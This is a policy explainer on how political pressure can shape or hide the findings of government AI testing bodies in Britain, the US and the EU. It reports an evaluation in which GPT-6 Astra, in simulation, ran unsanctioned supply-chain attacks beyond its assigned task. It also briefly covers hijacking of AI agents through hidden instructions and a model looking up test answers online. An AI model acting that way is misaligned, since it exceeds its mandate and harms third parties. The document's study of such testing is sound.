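# Keeping government AI evaluation bodies independent of political pressure

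## What do government AI evaluation bodies do, and what would make one independent?

A government AI evaluation body tests advanced AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and reports what the models can do, what risks they carry and how well their safeguards work. Britain and the United States each have one, and the European Union has given the job to an office of the European Commission. These bodies are part of governments that have an interest in the results. Ministers may hope to attract AI investment, help a domestic company against a foreign one, or avoid alarming the public. A body is independent to the extent that these interests don't change what it finds or publishes.

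### A test before release

In an evaluation, testers give a model set tasks under controlled conditions and record what it does. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in an early account of its work that its evaluations aim to measure capabilities that may pose risks, such as the ability to break into a computer network. Testers now also examine how easily a user can get past a model's safeguards and what the model does without being told to.

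The UK's AI Security Institute ran a test of that last kind before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It wanted to know whether Astra, when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, would attack systems outside the exercise, as other AI systems had done in several recent incidents. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did touched a real system. They also switched off the classifiers, filters that block hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them. Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. Astra ran such attacks in 29.2%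 of the simulations (Constantin, 2026), a higher rate than the institute found for two earlier OpenAI models.

A finding is what a test showed, together with its uncertainty. The uncertainty matters here because Astra acted in a simulation with its filters off. The 29.2% figure measures what the model tends to attempt under those conditions, not how often a customer's copy would attack anyone.

The company is usually the first to use a finding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document dated 3 September, has sections on the UK institute's evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (whether people can follow what it is doing). The institute published its own account of the attack simulations later, on 28 September. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists policy officials, national security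 partners, foreign governments and the public as users.

Ministers sometimes use findings directly. After the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned company leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that the threat to them was changing. According to the law firm Wiggin, they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Later that month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

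A finding is different from the decision based on it. People who answer to voters should decide whether to ban a model, delay it, warn businesses or do nothing, and they may weigh things that no test measures, such as trade or relations with an ally. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham's policy response was to call for a deal among the G20 countries in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Another prime minister could have responded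 to the same letter by funding more research and seeking no deal, without interfering with the finding.

In the United States, findings have had less influence on decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in the summer of 2026. The US center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome. Nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to the center. This lack of influence is a separate problem from a lack of independence, which arises when officials rewrite or withhold findings rather than ignore them.

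### The three main bodies

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's description of it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Formally, it reports to Lutnick through the head of NIST, who is also its acting director, but who controls it in practice is less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick invited two White House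 officials to co-manage the center, Michael Kratsios (head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy) and Sean Cairncross (the National Cyber Director). According to the same report, three of the center's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

The UK institute dates from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister, and took its present name in February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham, now prime minister, broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet, so the institute ultimately answers to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet, but Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech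 Governance*, found it unclear how much of this work he would oversee day to day. The government published Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Until the end of September 2026, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced two new roles for her, one at the institute and one advising the AI Taskforce, a unit whose brief includes the growth that AI might bring.

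The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the EU AI Office in 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy. The Office's staff answer through the head of that directorate to the commissioner responsible for technology. Its job is wider than that of the other two bodies because it also helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, so the same organisation both makes findings and helps decide how to act on them.

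### The parts of independence

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the US center an independent division of the Commerce Department, in the same sentence that has its officials reporting informally to an office of the White House, on the word of two former officials. "Independent" is too loose a word to settle whether that is a contradiction. It helps to split independence into six parts:

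- choosing what to test
- choosing the method
- stating the finding
- releasing the finding
- hiring and dismissing staff
- controlling money and access to models

A superior could have interfered with the Astra test through the choice of subject, the method, the wording or the release. Somebody had to choose to test for unsanctioned attacks, out of everything a new model might do wrong. A superior who controls that choice can keep a subject off the list, so that no test ever produces an awkward result. The method mattered just as much. Had the testers left the filters on, they would have measured something closer to the product that customers use, and the rate would probably have been lower, since the filters exist to block this activity. Either method is defensible for some purpose, so a person who wanted a particular answer could pick the method that gave it without falsifying a number.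 The wording could also be chosen to give a different impression, since "attacked in 29.2% of simulations" and "held back in seven out of ten" describe the same result. Finally, the institute needed to be able to publish the report.

Political pressure can also work through staffing and funding, though more slowly. A minister who cannot interfere with a test may be able to replace the person who runs it, or leave the body with too little money to run it well. ABC News puts the US center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year federal loan, and reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

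A body can have some of these parts of independence and lack others. Two people familiar with the US center told Transformer that it still tests frontier models, the most advanced ones, as it did under Biden. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But the White House removed a new director in April 2026 after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. From the outside, the center appears to have kept its testing work but lost control over its leadership and the release of its results. The UK institute is in roughly the opposite position. In September 2026 it published a finding that was probably unwelcome to OpenAI, but that same month it had no say in whether it would get access to the next models.

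### Why access depends on consent

ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A government can buy a car to test, but an unreleased AI model exists only on computers its developer controls, and no US federal or British law obliges the developer to give testers access. US testing relies on voluntary agreements that began under Biden, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump asked the leading companies for a further voluntary pact built on "tremendous self-policing". eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan has defended Britain's voluntary system while declining to rule out legislation.

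Waiting for the release solves only part of the problem. Testers can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but that version has its filters on, and the Astra test needed them off. Some models never go on general sale. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

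Testers don't need anyone's consent to evaluate open-weight models, because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute has measured the hacking abilities of two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about equal to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The EU's AI Act also gives the Commission the legal power to demand access to general-purpose models, including closed ones.

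Companies that agree to testing also benefit from it. The British factsheet describes developers using the institute's results to strengthen their safeguards, and Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. The weakness of this arrangement is that a company unhappy with one finding could decline to share its next model. Anthropic gave a different reason for the narrow release of Mythos 5.1, saying that it was coordinating with the US government on wider access.

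### Politicians and companies

An evaluation body can be independent of politicians without being independent of AI companies, or the reverse. It might be free of its minister and still soften its findings to keep a company's goodwill, or it might be tough with companies and do whatever its minister asks.

The two are still connected, because a company can influence the testers through the government. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot dismiss the head of the US center, cut its budget or block a report, but their lobbyists can talk to people who can. If a senior official then tells the center to drop a test or tone down a summary, the staff receive an ordinary instruction and may never learn who asked for it. Critics quoted by ABC News have a similar fear, that the White House connection could lead to findings "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", though the article gives no example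 of an altered finding. The dispute over export controls suggests that companies do have this kind of access. According to Transformer, the president was listening to business leaders, and a White House economic official pressed for terms friendlier to industry. That dispute was about a policy decision, though, and nobody is reported to have asked for a different test result.

Governments can also use companies to put pressure on another country's evaluation body. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep their newest models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation. If the report is right, the institute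 lost early access because of a US request, which rules binding British ministers would not have prevented.

A body is captured when it serves the interests of those it examines, or of its political sponsors, instead of its mandate. Capture is a lasting condition, so a single instance of lobbying does not establish it. It can happen without orders, because staff who expect trouble over a subject may leave it out of their evaluations. Contact with industry is weak evidence for or against capture. The US center is industry's official point of contact, which creates an opening for capture, but a body that tests companies' unreleased models has to talk to those companies. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which could reflect self-interest, a sincere wish for a stronger tester, or quite possibly both.

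### Formal and practical independence

Formal independence is the protection a body has in statute or written rules. Practical independence is how far it reaches and releases its findings without interference. Neither guarantees the other. The US center has little formal independence because no statute sets out its present responsibilities. The UK institute also has little, since a new prime minister could move it to another department within days of taking office, but its publication record suggests a fair amount of practical independence.

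Outsiders can't easily tell how independent such a body is, because successful interference leaves little for them to see. A body that publishes nothing unwelcome to its minister may have been silenced, or may have found nothing unwelcome. Even open publication can be ambiguous. The Prime Minister's office published the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter of 29 November on the government's website a day after its date, and the institute also posted it, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, under the names of its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). But Burnham was arguing for international action on AI that same day, and the letter helped him. Publishing a finding that undercut a policy he had already announced would be a much harder test of independence. The Astra report is better evidence, though mainly of independence from a company, because it was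 awkward for OpenAI and no British minister had an obvious reason to mind.

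## At which points can politics change or hide a finding?

An evaluation has eight steps. Somebody chooses a model and a risk to study, gets access to the model, designs the test, analyses the results, drafts a report, obtains clearance (the approvals the report needs) and releases the report, and officials then use it. An invented case shows what a superior could do at each step. An evaluation body plans to test whether a new model from a domestic company can break into a corporate network unaided. The minister in charge has praised that company for months and would like a reassuring report.

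### Before the test

The simplest way to prevent a finding is to keep the body busy with other work, such as testing foreign models. Setting priorities is part of a minister's job, so even a written order to do this would look normal. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted in a letter to the Commerce Department. That instruction is public and the subject may well deserve study, but it gives testers less time for other tests, and the ones they never run leave no record. The minister may not even need an order, since praising one line of work and not funding another has much the same effect.

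Evidence from policy evaluation, a neighbouring field, suggests that influence matters most when the research questions are set. *Evaluation under contract*, by the LSE GV314 Group, surveyed about 200 academics who had evaluated policies for the British government. Their reports supported the policy in 23% of cases when the researchers set the questions (43 people), 50% when the department did (80 people), and 57% when they set them together (44 people). These groups were small, and departments may have controlled the questions more tightly for policies that were already going well, so the gap doesn't prove that their control made the reports more favourable. Pressure at later stages had no statistically significant link with favourable reports.

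The next step is access, which in Britain and the United States depends on the company's consent. A minister can limit testing by doing nothing when a company stalls. This leaves no order on record, only a line in the report listing what the testers could not examine. The length of access also matters. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Testers can try fewer things in one month than in three, but the change is not evidence of interference, because companies have commercial reasons to want a short wait.

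Test design leaves more room for political influence. The testers must decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how well the simulated network is defended. If they give the model too little time, it will fail, and the report will accurately record a failure. One academic told the LSE group that a department had refused to let the team compare a government scheme with a realistic control group, which left an answer "not worth having".

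The design also sets the threshold at which a result counts as alarming. If our model breaks in on 10% of attempts, it passes with a threshold of 20% and fails with one of 5%. Somebody who moves the threshold after seeing the results can reverse the conclusion, and only people who know the original figure will notice. A dated public test plan would expose the change. The June executive order instead sets up a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency determine when a model crosses the threshold. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to land just below it, which is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing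 whether the threshold moved.

### From results to report

After a test, analysts decide which results count. CAISI found three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 completed a task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, by looking up the solution online. Counting those runs as successes makes the model look more capable. A real attacker would use the internet too, but the exercises are meant to measure hacking skill, so an honest analyst could either count the runs or exclude them.

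A minister is more likely to ask staff to double-check a worrying result than to leave out a particular test run, since few ministers would know enough to single one out. Double-checking sounds like good practice, but if staff do it only for worrying results, they will correct errors that made the model look dangerous and miss errors that made it look safe. This distorts the findings without anyone ordering it, and the only trace is in the test logs and analysis files, which outsiders seldom see.

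The choice of headline measure matters as well. Our model succeeds on 10% of attempts, so it fails on 90%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row all fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The same test result can be truthfully reported as an attack that "succeeds one time in ten" or one that "succeeds at least once in ten tries, 65% of the time." The minister's press office would prefer the first description, and a body hoping for a bigger budget might prefer the second. The 65% figure is more useful when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, and the 10% figure when the first failure alerts the defenders.

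The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the model always breaks into one network in ten and never into the other nine. It succeeds on 10% of attempts, but trying the same network ten times doesn't raise its chance of success. A report is harder to spin if it gives the single-attempt rate, the measured rate over repeated attempts and the number of attempts.

The US center faced this choice when it was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers attacks in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks for a user. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated the attacks, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The results of a later hacking competition, designed with help from the British and American bodies,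 could support two very different but honest headlines. In *Your AI agent can be compromised*, Dziemian (2026) announced on behalf of the organiser, Gray Swan, that no model was immune. Yet attackers succeeded on only 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant.

Outside researchers describe political pressure most often at the drafting stage. In the LSE survey, 52% said that the department had asked for at least one substantial change, one that affected the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Of those asked, 74% compromised, 20% made the changes as asked and 5% refused. One respondent described an official who demanded an extra set of figures four days before the deadline, expecting them to flatter the programme. When they didn't, the official wanted them taken out. After days of emails and phone calls, the figures were removed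 from the executive summary, the part that a minister or journalist is most likely to read. Emails and successive drafts record such requests, but those records stay inside the government.

Pressure on evaluators is common in other fields. *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association and found that 42% of respondents had felt pressure to misrepresent findings, usually to make them look better. Only 37% of those surveyed replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Among evaluators who had experienced pressure, 49% in Germany and 90% in Switzerland had experienced it more than once, according to a comparison cited by Social Science Space (2016). Most of these evaluators assess public programmes, so the rates may not apply to AI testing.

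A request for changes can also be right. Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, argue that pressure on evaluators can be positive as well as negative. A senior official who points out an overstated claim in our draft helps us improve the draft. A useful test is whether the official would have wanted the same correction if the result had pointed the other way.

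A superior who has to clear a report can hold it up by not replying. A refusal usually produces a document or a conversation that somebody remembers, but a delay produces neither, and the company may have replaced the model by the time approval arrives. Long approval chains make delays more likely, even if nobody means to suppress anything. If each of five approvers has an independent 10% chance of stalling a report, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will.

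### Release and use

A superior who wants to hide a finished report normally has to order staff to withhold it, classify it or publish it when few people will notice. Classification is the most powerful of these because staff who then disclose the finding may be committing a crime. It can also be justified, since a report on our model might include instructions for breaking into a network. The June executive order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and leaves officials to decide what that means.

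A general ban is hard to hide. When officials told CAISI to stop publishing, the Wall Street Journal found out, and Gizmodo's summary of its reporting names one of the officials. An order about one report, known to four or five people, is much less likely to come out. Freedom-of-information requests can help, but slowly. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes how the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records on the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents.

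Officials can misuse a finding after the testing is done, without giving the testers any orders. They can quote only the reassuring parts, leave out the uncertainty, or cite a test to support a decision they made for other reasons. Anyone can catch this by comparing the official's words with the report, provided the report is public. In June 2026 the administration acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a weakness in its safeguards. A Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials had released little about what researchers from Amazon had found. The decision may have been correct, but the public couldn't check it against the findings.

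Officials can also fail to keep findings separate from decisions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). If a release depends on the testers' approval, everyone who wants the model released has a reason to pressure the testers.

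### Self-censorship

Staff may also drop a subject before anyone asks them to. Suppose a tester on our imaginary team watched a colleague's report sit in clearance for five months. When the next model arrives, the tester proposes studying something less awkward. The tester can always give a professional reason, because there are more topics than time to study them. The minister gave no order and may not know there was a choice. A single dismissal or stalled report can affect many later choices this way without leaving a document for an investigator to find.

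Vague lines of authority probably make it worse. Staff at the US center who report informally to a White House office, as ABC News described, can guess without being told which results that office would dislike.

The LSE group looked for signs of "docility", their word for researchers yielding without any pressure. They reasoned that if docility were common, departments would trust experienced contractors to write friendly reports and would leave them alone. The most experienced researchers were somewhat less likely than first-timers to complain of too much contact with officials, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against widespread self-censorship among academics, but it rests on their own accounts, and they have an interest in appearing independent.

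Academics are also better placed to resist pressure than the staff of an evaluation body, because an academic who annoys a department still has a university job and a reputation that depends on independence. A government tester works for the people the finding may embarrass. In the LSE group's coding of 206 published reports, 62% of those by in-house researchers were positive about the policy, compared with 52% of those by academics, which is weak evidence for the same point. The group thinks it helps to have a layer of research managers between the researchers and the policy officials. Several respondents said that these managers protected the integrity of the work against their own colleagues.

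### When silence counts as bad news

An economist might doubt that suppressing a finding can work, because people will draw their own conclusions from an unpublished result. The argument goes back to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, about sellers who know more than their buyers and can prove what they know.

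A minister deciding whether to publish a test result is in the seller's position. In a simple example, the test has five equally likely results, from 1 (alarming) to 5 (reassuring). The minister can withhold a result but can't forge one, and wants the public to think as well of the model as possible. If people assume a withheld result is average, they take it to be a 3, so a minister with a 4 or a 5 gains by publishing. Once people realise this, they take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Now a minister with a 3 gains by publishing too. That lowers the average of the withheld results to 1.5, so a minister with a 2 also publishes. Only a 1 is still withheld, and everyone can infer it from the silence. Economists call this unravelling.

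If it worked for AI evaluations, suppression would be pointless. It needs several conditions, and government testing often fails to meet them:

- The public must know that a result exists. Outsiders may never hear that the body tested our model.
- Publishing must be cheap and safe. A report that contains attack methods is neither.
- People must know which result the minister wants. A minister who favours restrictions on a foreign model would welcome an alarming one.
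- People must pay attention and be able to act on their suspicion. A wary buyer can walk away from a sale, but a wary voter has no such simple response.
- Silence must have no innocent explanation.

Unravelling also doesn't prevent reshaping. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show. A minister under pressure to publish something could likewise publish the one-in-ten figure and leave out the 65%.

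The last condition on the list is the easiest for a government to undermine, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose that 20% of evaluations find something alarming and that officials withhold 80% of those. Suppose also that a share q of the reassuring evaluations goes unpublished for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff or a general secrecy rule. If an outsider knows that a test took place and sees no report, the chance that the finding was alarming is:

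0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × q) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8q)

Out of 100 evaluations, this gives:

| Share of reassuring findings unpublished (q) | Unpublished evaluations | Alarming share of the unpublished | Alarming share of the published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 40% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

Officials hide the same 16 alarming findings in every row. If they publish everything else, an outsider can infer that any missing finding is alarming. If they also withhold 30% of the other findings (q = 0.3), the outsider's estimate that a missing finding is alarming doubles from 20% to 40%. At q = 0.8, officials withhold both kinds of finding at the same rate, so the estimate stays at 20%. Blanket secrecy therefore hides suppression better than selective secrecy does. Selective secrecy makes the published record look too reassuring, since only 5% to 7% of published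 findings are alarming when the true figure is 20%, but anyone who keeps a list of the tests can see which results are missing and suspect that they are alarming. These percentages are invented, and an outsider who had to guess the real ones would be even less certain.

A government that keeps all findings secret also loses the ones it would have liked to publish. Senator Budd, a Republican, made this point to the White House after the reports about CAISI (Budd, 2026). In his letter, he praised the center's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked officials to let it publish "to the extent possible". A government that accepts this loss may be hiding something or may sincerely believe that the results are dangerous, and outsiders can't tell which from the ban alone.

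## What has happened to the US center since 2025?

Since January 2025, the US center has changed its name twice and lost two directors, plus a third who may never have formally started. It has published very little since June 2026. Some of this is documented in orders, letters and the center's own reports. The rest comes from journalists, and several of their sources are anonymous, so the table notes the evidence for each event.

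| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI | Press release |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan tells CAISI to test Chinese models for party talking points | Published plan |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Published report |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the directorship within days | Conflicting press reports |
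| 1 May 2026 | CAISI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Published report |
| May 2026 | Commerce Department deletes a web section on testing agreements | Press report |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published order |
| 9 June 2026 | Wall Street Journal reports an order to stop publishing | Unnamed sources |
| 26 June 2026 | Senator Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish | Letter |
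| 20 July 2026 | News breaks that director Chris Fall has resigned | Confirmed press report |
| 23 July 2026 | CAISI and the UK institute publish an assessment of Kimi K3 | Published report |
| 13 August 2026 | Representative Khanna questions Lutnick | Letter |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Press reports |
| 12 October 2026 | The Information reports a plan to move three officials to the White House | Unnamed official |
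| 8 November 2026 | AP reports that staff answer informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

### A new name and mission

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, kept it and renamed it in June 2025. Fortune (2025) had wrongly judged the institute "effectively done for" in February, after Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff.

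In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center's new mission still included testing for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but added assessments of foreign AI systems and of international competition. The center also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. That task is in tension with testing, because foreign regulators could use an alarming finding about an American model to justify such regulation.

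People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness, while the statement MacKenzie published welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The documents partly support both views. Biden's officials had also talked about innovation. In August 2024 CAISI, under its original name, said its work would "help accelerate safe AI innovation". Testing also continued after the change. The main change was a new duty to represent American interests abroad.

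In spring 2025, the press reported that NIST had told partner researchers to drop terms such as "AI safety". Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, supports the broader claim that Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners. In May 2026, NIST removed "Safety" from the name of its research consortium (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards body, but the consortium's topics still included AI risks and chemical and biological security. Partners could still study dangers despite the new wording, though some may have taken it as a signal to propose other work.

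### Tests of Chinese models

The Action Plan gave the center a political subject by ordering it to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The order, as archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also covers censorship and tells the center to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". The plan deals with political slant in American models through purchasing rules instead, which let agencies buy only from developers whose systems are "objective". It also tells NIST to delete references to misinformation from its AI risk framework, although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

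The center published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, with "shortcomings and risks" in the title. It published a second DeepSeek evaluation in May 2026, and Budd later cited both as examples of useful public work. Between the two, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It followed the methods of the first DeepSeek report and compared DeepSeek's scores with those of American models, so readers can check how much the conclusions depend on the method.

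The results depend a good deal on which American model DeepSeek V3.1 is compared with. It scored below OpenAI's GPT-5 on all eight capability tests, but above Anthropic's Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, by 77.6% to 66.7% on one of them. It also scored above gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that anyone can download, on six of the eight tests, and below it on the two hacking tests. It was therefore true that Chinese models trailed the American leaders, but a business choosing a model to download would have wanted the comparison with gpt-oss. The center published all these figures, so readers could make that comparison themselves.

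The censorship test depends more on judgement. Its score is the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about a set of topics. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing in only one language could have made the model look heavily censored or fairly open. Someone also has to decide what counts as a talking point. The center had expanded its set of questions since the first DeepSeek report and warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. It also asked GPT-5 the same questions, which gives readers a baseline.

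Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, raised a broader concern about who controls such tests. In an interview with Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, she called evaluations a policy tool and feared that they would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". She was talking about the administration's plans for testing in general, and the published scores give no sign that anyone altered a result. The documents establish political influence only over the choice of subject.

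### The director who lasted days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. All accounts agree that he lost the post within days, but they differ on whether he was fired. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the version closest to the department's, that it selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Her outlet, the conservative Daily Signal, corrected an earlier version of the story, which had said that Burns would leave CAISI. ABC News says he was "hired and then fired", and Goldman writes that he was dismissed after days on the job.

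These versions could all be true, since a new director can be filling in forms and running the office in the same week. The more important disagreement is over who made the decision and why. The department presented the decision as its own. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. In the August letter posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna gives the same motive, but as something "many believe". Unnamed officials gave reporters another reason, saying that nobody had told them about the appointment.

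The department could reasonably have objected that Burns would oversee tests of his recent employer's models. It doesn't seem to have done so, saying only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Fall was a credible replacement who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science. None of the accounts connects the change to a test result. The change mattered for independence mainly because it showed the center's staff how quickly a director could be replaced.

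In early May the center announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements, without explanation. This took away an official record of which companies had agreed to what. The deletion isn't evidence that the agreements had ended, because the testing continued.

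The public had no right to the center's results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. The center had been free to publish and mostly chose what to publish, but it was not required to publish anything.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt

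Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order is meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up its classified tests of hacking ability and its voluntary scheme for early access.

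The order does not name the center. It mentions the center's parent, NIST, only as the channel through which the three departments consult the Commerce Secretary when building the system. In the text that the White House issued, the NSA director decides whether a model crosses the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others, but NIST is not on the list. The order therefore does not guarantee the government's main civilian testers a part in applying the system.

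The order contains no instruction to stop publishing. A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported such an instruction, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to "pause" public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

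Other evidence makes the report credible. Budd and Khanna, who are from opposite parties, both wrote to the administration about it, though neither had independent proof. Five months later, AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The instruction has not been published, so its exact scope is unknown. It may have covered every model, only American ones, or only the hacking results that the new process was meant to handle.

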